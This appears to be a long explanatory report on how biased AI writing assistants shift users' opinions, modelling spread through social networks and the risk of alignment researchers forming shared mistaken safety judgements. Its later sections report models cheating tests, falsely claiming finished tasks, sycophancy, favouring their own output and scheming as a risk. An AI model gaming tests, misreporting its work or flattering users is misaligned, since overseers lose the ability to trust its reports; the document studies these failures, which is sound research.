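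The main analysis left out edits that changed which side a post took, since a user would be unlikely to share them. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, made such edits. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the drafting task, and the rest come from the task of improving posts.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT: against to for | GPT: for to against |
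|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 1% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Death penalty | 0% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

Some of these reversals are obvious. For example, one person mocked alarm about melting ice and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax", but Ministral's version presented the alarm as sincere and ended with "#ClimateAction".

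Smaller changes in score are harder to interpret, because the score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour. A feminist's wry post whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.97 may have become clearer without becoming more extreme. But greater clarity should raise the scores of supportive texts and lower those of opposing ones, so it can't easily explain a consistent shift in one direction. A cheerful tone might explain it, if the classifiers associate cheerfulness with support. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views moved its bias in the expected direction, so the scores do respond to political slant. Tone could also affect them, however, and ratings by human readers would be a better check.

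### How edits could spread through a network

To study what happens when many people read edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1. In every round, she combines that starting opinion with what she reads from others:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

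Here xᵢ(t) is her opinion in round t, and λᵢ is her stubbornness, the weight she gives her starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and these shares add up to 1. The function f converts j's actual opinion into the one expressed in j's edited post. Without an assistant, f(x) = x.

In the simplest version, the assistant changes an opinion x to f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. This leaves an opinion at the neutral point ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards ν, more strongly when m is smaller. If m and every λᵢ lie strictly between 0 and 1, opinions always settle. After each round, the largest distance between anyone's current and final opinion is at most m(1 − λ) times what it was before, where λ is the smallest λᵢ, that of the least stubborn person.

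The general formula for how far the assistant shifts the final opinions is

x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹(I − Λ)(ν**1** − Wx*)

where x̃ and x* list everyone's final opinions with and without the assistant, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the stubbornness values, I is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones, and C = (I − Λ)W. The last bracket is the gap between the assistant's neutral point and what each person would have heard from others without it. The inverse matrix adds up the effects that reach her through friends, friends of friends and so on.

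The formula becomes much simpler if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence. Let B be the one-off bias, meaning the average change the assistant makes to people's starting opinions when it edits them once. The group's average opinion then shifts by

B × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

The final shift is larger than the one-off bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ.

Suppose three neighbours, Irene, Paul and Sam, start with opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on closing the street. Each pays equal attention to the other two, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.75 and ν = 0.7. In the first round, Paul's post expresses an opinion of 0.55 and Sam's 0.775. Irene reads both, and their average is 0.6625, so her new opinion is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6625 = 0.57. The group's average rises from 0.5 to 0.54 in the first round and 0.564 in the second, and settles at 0.6.

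| | Starting opinion | First edited post | Final opinion without edits | Final opinion with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Paul | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sam | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The final shift is 0.1, twice the one-off bias of 0.05. The assistant makes Sam's first post slightly less favourable, but he still ends up more in favour than he would have without it, because he keeps reading the others' edited posts.

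The researchers then simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, replacing the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users had the assistant edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion always shifted in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when users were not very stubborn, the population was almost evenly split, and the assistant favoured the smaller side.

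The figure of 8.9 is an upper extreme and depends heavily on stubbornness (λ), the weight people give to their starting opinion. In the linear version, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 9 when λ is 0.1, 2.3 when it is 0.3, and 1 when it is 0.5. People who give at least half the weight to their starting opinion would therefore damp the assistant's bias instead of amplifying it. The fitted curves may not stay within this limit, but their multiplier also falls as stubbornness rises.

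### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

An assistant can also explain other people's posts to readers. On the social network X, readers can press "Explain this post" to have Grok, xAI's model, add three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, producing 1,170 claims, and used GPT-5.4 to classify each claim's stance.

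For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38) and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

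This alone would be weak evidence of a bias in Grok, since the pro-life posts might simply have contained claims that were easier to support. But the researchers also removed each of X's four content guidelines in turn and ran the same posts again. The only guideline that affected the bias was an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views.) Including it increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

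The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) attributes the imbalance to the guideline's words about mainstream narratives. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers removed the whole guideline, including the word "based". The experiment still shows that a platform can change a model's leaning with one line of text. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, and nobody measured whether Grok's explanations changed readers' opinions.

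### How realistic the network model is

In the model, people respond to an edited post as if its author had written every word. This assumption is reasonable for unlabelled posts. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews evidence that people increasingly can't distinguish AI text from human writing, and *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that undisclosed AI changes had no significant effect on readers' trust. Telling readers that AI was involved often lowers their trust in the author, but it may not reduce the text's influence on their opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages were about equally persuasive with and without a label.

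How strongly people respond to one another is less clear. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments support Friedkin and Johnsen's model in small and medium-sized groups. People in such groups are often trying to reach a decision together, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore most of it. The researchers chose the stubbornness values in the simulations rather than measuring them on Twitter.

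The model also leaves out any effect on the writer. Irene's edited posts change what Paul and Sam think, but publishing them doesn't make her own view more favourable. The co-writing experiments suggest that it might, which would add to the shift. On the other hand, the simulated users with an assistant accept every edit, while real users can reject one that misstates their view.

A third assumption is that the assistant's leaning stays constant. Companies replace models and withdraw features. LinkedIn, for example, withdrew its tool for improving posts shortly after the researchers submitted their paper. The leaning could also change with users' beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a model in which the AI's position tracks what its user believed in the past. If the neutral point in the three-neighbour example always equalled the group's current average,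 the assistant would not move that average from 0.5.

### Assistants with different leanings

People can also use different assistants or switch between them. If all the assistants pull equally hard, the group's average in the linear model with equal influence depends only on the average neutral point. If one of the three neighbours switched to an assistant with a neutral point of 0.3, the average neutral point would fall from 0.7 to 0.57, and the group would settle at 0.53 instead of 0.6. If equal numbers of people used assistants with neutral points of 0.7 and 0.3, the group's average would not move.

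This balance could hide a growing division if people choose assistants that share their views and mostly read posts by people who agree with them. For example, suppose two separate groups have average opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, and their assistants have neutral points of 0.9 and 0.1. With the same stubbornness and strength of pull as before, the groups end up at 0.75 and 0.25. The overall average is still 0.5, but the gap between the groups has grown from 0.2 to 0.5.

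Switching providers may not add much variety at present. The editing biases were similar across model families, and Röttger and colleagues never found two of their three models significantly distorting readers' impressions in opposite directions. Forecasting gives a rough idea of how much models' errors overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

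A standard formula treats n sources whose errors have correlation r as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent sources, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. The overlap may grow, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. But Grok had a pro-life slant, while most models edited abortion posts in the opposite direction, so platforms can make models differ by giving them different instructions.

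Shared errors in models matter only if people adopt them. Spiro tested whether they do, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no remaining link after accounting for movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

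### When models learn from their users

Tsirtsis and colleagues kept the assistant fixed while opinions changed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model and its users learn from each other. The researchers fear that this could lead to lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user receives new, imperfect evidence and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. She mistakenly treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, and so becomes too confident. The AI then passes her increased confidence on to the other users in its next report.

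Suppose a group consists of one AI and N − 1 users. Let a be the AI's trust in each user and b each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)ab is below 1, new evidence eventually corrects early errors and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group counts its old beliefs again faster than new evidence arrives, and becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if a and b both exceed 0.1.

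Lock-in may be harder than that suggests, because the AI's trust in each person could fall as the group grows. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, so that a = 1/(N − 1), the condition would become b > 1, and users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The result also assumes that the AI learns only from its users and that they never correct for the double counting.

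Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each starting with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert who saw and summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, so such a loop can produce extreme agreement among language models. However, the researchers told the simulated people to consult the expert, specified how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. People who read the news or talk to one another could behave differently.

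To study real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three model updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

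These data don't show that people's beliefs converged, let alone on something false. People's messages reflect what they want help with, and an update to a model can change which tasks they bring to it. The researchers couldn't rule out other changes around the same dates, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. They suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. To test for effects on a group, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different versions of the extension, because people who discuss a topic would pass its effects on to each other.

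## Researchers who think about AI alignment with a model's help

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a particular system does. Much of their work is reading, arguing and writing, which they can now do with the kind of system they study. In the co-writing experiments, a few minutes with a one-sided assistant shifted people's attitudes to social media. A similar shift among alignment researchers could affect whether a company releases a dangerous model.

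### Work that a test can check

Suppose Nadia, an alignment researcher at an AI company, wants a model to stop lying to its users. She trains it on new examples and runs a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. If the model now lies in 12% of the cases instead of 40%, her method worked on that benchmark. It doesn't matter whether she got the idea from a colleague or a chatbot, because she would have seen from the score if it was bad.

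Then the company asks her whether its next model is safe to release. She worries that it may be scheming, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. She can't release the model to see whether it causes a disaster, so she relies on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. She has to judge what this evidence implies about situations she hasn't tested, and she has no score to check her judgment against.

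Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include Nadia's decision about the next model and decisions about which lines of research deserve more money.

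Most projects include both well-defined tasks and tasks that require judgment. Even an automated search for bad behaviour requires someone to choose which behaviours to look for and decide how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

### The argument for concern

Many alignment researchers could come to share the same mistaken view of whether an AI system is safe, each believing that she had worked it out for herself. This could happen if four things are true: researchers use models heavily when they think and write; those models lean towards certain answers on alignment questions; the effects that experiments found in the public also occur in experts; and nobody is likely to notice when a researcher reaches a wrong conclusion as a result.

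### How much researchers use models

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its research staff's use of coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November update. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day, and agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

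Most of this is programming and related work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. In the September report, high-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced, and OpenAI emphasised that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

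The share of text is a poor measure of influence, however. Advice to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines. Models also contribute some ideas. The researchers interviewed for the November update complained about agents' research judgement and said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But The Rundown AI reports that they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

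In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing, not coding, accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. About 68% had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Scientists asked the model to propose research questions in about 23% of the messages about ideas, and to improve an idea they already had in about 36%. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after only about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, but nearly half of the survey's respondents found checking difficult.

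Neither group consists of alignment researchers. OpenAI's figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computers, and the academics had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Alignment researchers at AI companies have the same tools as their colleagues, so they probably use them heavily for code. It is less certain how much they rely on models when forming their views.

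### Whether models lean on alignment questions

A model could favor opinions common in its training data, its developer's approach, or its own earlier output. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, described something like a bias towards the developer's approach in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a post from early 2024. Whenever the conversation turned to alignment, Claude tried to present Constitutional AI as the solution, even when its arguments for the method's relevance made little sense. Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic, Claude's developer, for training a model with the help of a written list of principles. In another conversation, Claude passionately defended studying a neural network "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches.

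Demski believes that Anthropic only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. Claude may have become defensive of its own background, as people often do, or it may have learned that someone who explains an idea in depth usually likes it. Either could have produced the leaning without Anthropic planning it.

Demski also found that Claude enthusiastically agreed with whatever he said and repeated his points back to him. The same assistant can agree with people who have firm views and steer those who don't, so this need not conflict with its promotion of Constitutional AI. These are one person's impressions, mostly of versions older than Claude 3, so they are weak evidence about the models researchers use now.

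More recent evidence suggests that models favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI had faced. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. So if Nadia asks a model to compare its research plan with hers, the answer may be biased. The same bias could affect some measurements of AI progress. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but the index behind these figures relies partly on Claude's ratings.

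A participant in a grant-writing day on AI safety has described what a leaning towards common views might look like in practice. The lead author opened the day by presenting ten ideas from ChatGPT as the starting point. The group dropped its planned brainstorming session and spent the day on those ideas, and the finished document was nearly identical to ChatGPT's first answer. The project won funding even though, in the participant's opinion, the ideas were dull and about six years out of date. Other teams had already pursued them, and they had an American focus although the project was European.

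This report comes from one person, who opposes using AI to brainstorm. Nobody knows what the group would have come up with on its own, and the lead author, not ChatGPT, decided to ignore suggestions from people in the room. But the case illustrates how a model can shape a project without making a persuasive argument. ChatGPT's list came first, and nobody reopened the question. The feedback is also worrying, because getting funded taught the applicants that their approach had worked.

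These observations make a leaning on alignment plausible, as does the finding that models from different families lean the same way on topics such as gun control and feminism, but none of them measures it directly. Researchers could do so by asking models from several developers the same disputed questions, such as whether current safety training will still work on much more capable systems, while varying the wording and the opinion the user seems to hold. To detect bias toward a developer, they could describe each company's safety methods without their names or origins, then check whether models rate them differently once the names are added. Comparing the answers with alignment researchers' opinions would show where models differ from the field, though the models could be right in those cases.

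### Whether experts are affected

The effects are probably smaller in experts. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people had entrenched views, while an alignment researcher may have defended her position for years. She has already heard most of the arguments an assistant could suggest, and she is more likely to spot a bad one. Any shift that comes from learning new facts should therefore be small.

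But expertise protects people best when they regularly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day. Nobody has yet been able to check a prediction about how a system far more capable than people will behave, so an alignment researcher can be experienced and confident without being accurate. She also works on the questions she is least certain about. She may have a fixed view on whether misaligned AI is dangerous but no settled opinion on whether a new experiment is evidence about scheming. On that second question, a model's suggestion could influence her much as it could influence someone who pauses after typing "Social media is".

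Expertise might even make some shifts in belief last longer. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, people who explained an answer they had not given kept more of the resulting shift than people who only confirmed it. An expert who accepts a suggestion can find better reasons for it than a layperson could, and may persuade herself with them, though whether experts respond this way is a guess.

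Alignment researchers are also exposed for longer. The earlier calculation of how sessions add up shows the effect for a layperson and an expert who both start 2 points from the assistant's position. The layperson writes about the topic once, which closes 20% of the gap and moves him 0.4 points. The expert's first session closes only 5% of the gap, or 0.1 points, but she works with the assistant every day, and 97% of her shift remains the next morning. By the end of the fifth session she has moved 0.43 points, further than the layperson, and her shift eventually levels off at about 1.27 points.

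These numbers show that experts would not be protected just because a single session changed their beliefs much less than other people's. They rest on the same assumptions as the earlier numbers, so they don't show that experts end up more affected than other people.

Experiments on laypeople can't settle this. The closest result on skilled people described so far is Spiro's analysis of forecasters, which found no detectable pull towards models' answers but would probably have missed a small one. A better experiment would ask alignment researchers to assess unfamiliar safety proposals with assistants randomly assigned to favour or oppose them, then ask for their opinions again a month later. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people in each group, which is a lot for a specialised field. Having each researcher assess several proposals, with the assistant's leaning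 varied between them, would reduce the number considerably.

### Whether anyone would notice the errors

Bowkis and colleagues make the most thorough case that errors in alignment research could go unnoticed. They consider a plan in which AI agents help develop safety techniques for the next generation of agents, which then do the same for the generation after that. At each step, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. The researchers assume that the agents doing the work are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and catastrophically wrong without anyone sabotaging it.

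Part of the reason is that when developers train a model on people's approval, they remove the errors that people notice. Suppose a body of work contains 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. She finds 10 errors and misses 10. If training removes errors at the same rates, 1 obvious error and 9 subtle ones remain, and she finds about 2 and misses about 8. She now finds 82% fewer errors but misses only 18% fewer, so the work seems to her to have improved far more than it has.

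Models may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not check the file names. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully, and eventually some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

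Another problem arises even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents work. As an invented example, suppose Nadia starts with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, each pass doubles the odds that it is safe, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

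Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes the tests as easily as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory could hardly lower it, because they would provide no evidence that the theory is right. People share assumptions too, but agents with the same weights and training data have more in common than most colleagues do. A researcher who consults the same model as her reviewer loses some of the value of a second opinion.

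Other sciences have survived long periods of error. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because the observation that refutes an overconfident assessment could be the behaviour of a misaligned system that someone has already released.

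The paper gives an argument but doesn't measure how often this happens. It cites evidence that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so they are weak evidence about the errors that people miss. It is also uncertain whether AI-generated research is worse than human research in this respect. Human researchers write for referees and funders, so their errors also tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. To compare the two, someone would have to plant known errors in research by people and by AI agents, or wait until later work revealed the real ones.

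Demski's experience with mathematics suggests how the problem could grow. Models' proofs looked plausible but often assumed what they were supposed to prove. The early ones were obviously bad. Claude 3.5 produced the first one that fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the flaws in proofs from o1, a later OpenAI model. He worried that models would become convincing faster than they became correct, and that an AI company would adopt a safety method because a model's argument for it was so persuasive.

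Demski argues that an AI whose ideas sound good but don't work could fail to solve alignment and still help build a more powerful successor, because the two kinds of idea face different tests. A proposal to make a model more capable either raises the model's scores soon after someone tries it or doesn't, so people can discard the failures. But a safety method that works now and fails in a more powerful system will pass every test available today. A natural objection is that such an AI is just weak and should be equally bad at both tasks, so the danger should not arise. The objection is right that better models will make fewer mistakes overall. It fails only if their judgement on questions without feedback improves more slowly than their performance on questions with it.

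A later case in mathematics shows how good feedback helps correct errors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results by an internal model, many with formal versions. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The error had spread to other papers, as a shared assumption would, but a reader could point to it and nobody could dispute it. Nobody can point to an equally clear error in a mistaken judgement about whether an honesty test is relevant to scheming.

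### The case for working with models

Nadia would have biases even without an assistant. A researcher who uses a model should be compared with the same researcher working without one, whose judgement may not be very good. She may not know that someone refuted her idea years ago, and her friends may share her opinions. A model can point her to earlier work, raise objections at any hour and argue for a position that nobody around her holds. Demski observed that models help beginners more than experts, so people who are new to alignment and have no experienced colleagues may benefit most.

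There is direct evidence that models can do well on work with clear tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems in smaller models. These included deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

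For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than those that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because for all ten problems the top method also improved scores on a separate benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing mostly reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations too, and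 still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' ideas were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, however, the agents dropped their usual approach when a different one scored better. The benchmarks also limited the effect of cheating. Monitoring found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method.

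All this depended on people having chosen good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on this point. They show that agents can find effective methods when someone has defined success, which is compatible with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that nobody can define success for the most important judgements.

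A model could also improve researchers' judgement on questions they have no way to test. Its influence is harmful only if it leads them away from the truth, and a model trained on a large literature might give more accurate answers than they would. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, an ordinary chatbot improved accuracy even though it favoured the user's initial leaning.

But advice that makes each researcher more accurate can still make the field as a whole less accurate. Suppose eleven researchers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 70% of the time, each researcher becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 70%. If the researchers already think so much alike that they count as only three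 independent people, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and they would do better to follow the model. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how varied the field's opinions are and how good the model is, neither of which is easy to measure on unresolved alignment questions.

### Which alignment work the argument reaches

The argument is weak wherever a test can reject a bad idea soon after someone proposes it. The table shows how this applies to five kinds of work.

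| Kind of work | What would reveal a mistake | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a training method that improves a benchmark score | Unseen test cases | Very little |
| Proving a theorem about AI systems | A proof checker | Very little to the proof, but fully to whether its definitions fit real systems |
| Deciding what a benchmark should measure | Failures that the benchmark missed, if someone finds them | Largely |
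| Choosing which research to pursue or fund | Other groups' results, often years later | Largely, since nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found |
| Judging whether the evidence shows that a model is safe | Possibly only the model's behaviour after release | Fully |

The value of the work higher in the table depends on the work lower down. If a model has wrongly persuaded Nadia that lying in test conversations is a good guide to scheming, a team of agents can keep improving the score and she will still learn nothing about the danger she cares about.

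It also matters which way a model's bias runs. If the model makes researchers too worried about the next system, a useful product may be delayed, but they can run more tests and discover that they were wrong. If it makes them too confident, the company may release the system before they discover the mistake. An assistant that favours its developer's methods, as Claude once seemed to Demski to do, would tend to err towards confidence when researchers ask whether those methods are good enough.

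## Warnings, working methods and rules for assistants

Telling people about an assistant's bias, the simplest protection against it, did not detectably reduce the shift in their opinions in the second experiment of the 2026 co-writing study. This was true both for participants warned before they wrote and for those told immediately afterwards.

### Why the warnings may have failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had expected the warnings to work, because most people in the first experiment had not recognised the bias and similar messages had protected people from misinformation. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear at the same time as the biased suggestion and next to it.

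The messages were short and general. In a passage reproduced in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the researchers compare them to the notice under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Mor Naaman described them somewhat more strongly to Scientific American, saying the team told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. A writer who believes this still doesn't know which arguments the assistant is leaving out. Someone who hears about the bias only after writing has a harder task, because to correct her answer she would have to know how much the assistant had changed her view, and most participants thought it hadn't changed theirs at all.

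Williams-Ceci said that the messages made no "dent" in the shift, but also that they didn't "reliably" reduce it. The second description is safer, because the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Suppose the 1,097 participants were divided equally into four groups, with one writing alone, one using the assistant, and two using the assistant and receiving different messages. Each group would have about 274 people, and the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 0.17 standard deviations. Adjusting for the opinions people had given weeks earlier might reduce that to 0.12. If the assistant shifted opinions by 0.4 standard deviations, a warning could remove more than a quarter of the shift and the experiment could still estimate its benefit as zero. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a disclaimer, but it doesn't show that disclaimers are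 useless.

Warnings did help in a different task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system that made systematic errors helped with the first 60 images, and participants then classified 25 more on their own. In one experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and biases made participants less likely to adopt the system's bias. In another, warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without AI.

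The difference may be that the tissue task had a clear rule, so a participant who doubted the AI could look at the cells again and see that it was wrong. A writer who doubts a suggestion about the death penalty may check it and find that it is true. The bias is in which arguments the AI suggests, and she can't see that by checking them one at a time.

People may also discount an AI more easily when it openly argues with them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This is a mixed result for warnings because ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists. A warning that makes people distrust everything an assistant tells them makes them resist good arguments as well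 as bad ones.

### Asking a question instead of stating a view

Another approach is to change what the assistant produces. Marta could tell it, "I'm convinced that closing the street will reduce absences," or she could ask, "Would closing the street reduce absences?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute compared these two kinds of phrasing. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they were affirmative or negative, and in whether "I" or "the user" held the belief. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two models graded the responses for flattery, excessive agreement and other signs of sycophancy.

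Models showed almost no sycophancy when responding to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher when responding to statements. Among the statements, convictions produced the most sycophancy and plain assertions the least. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy fell most when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model received only the question.

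Part of the gap follows from how the researchers measured it. A neutral question doesn't reveal what the user thinks, so there is little to agree with. That is also why the method is useful, but a low score doesn't show that the answer was accurate or balanced. If a model leans towards one side on its own, a neutral question exposes the user to that leaning more directly. The tests also used single messages, but in a long conversation users often reveal their opinions eventually.

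*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to yes-or-no questions depend on what the user suggests. It compared how often the model answered yes when the user suggested yes with how often it answered yes when the user suggested no. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these two rates. If the model answers yes 80% of the time when the user suggests yes and 40% of the time when the user suggests no, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.3. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference.

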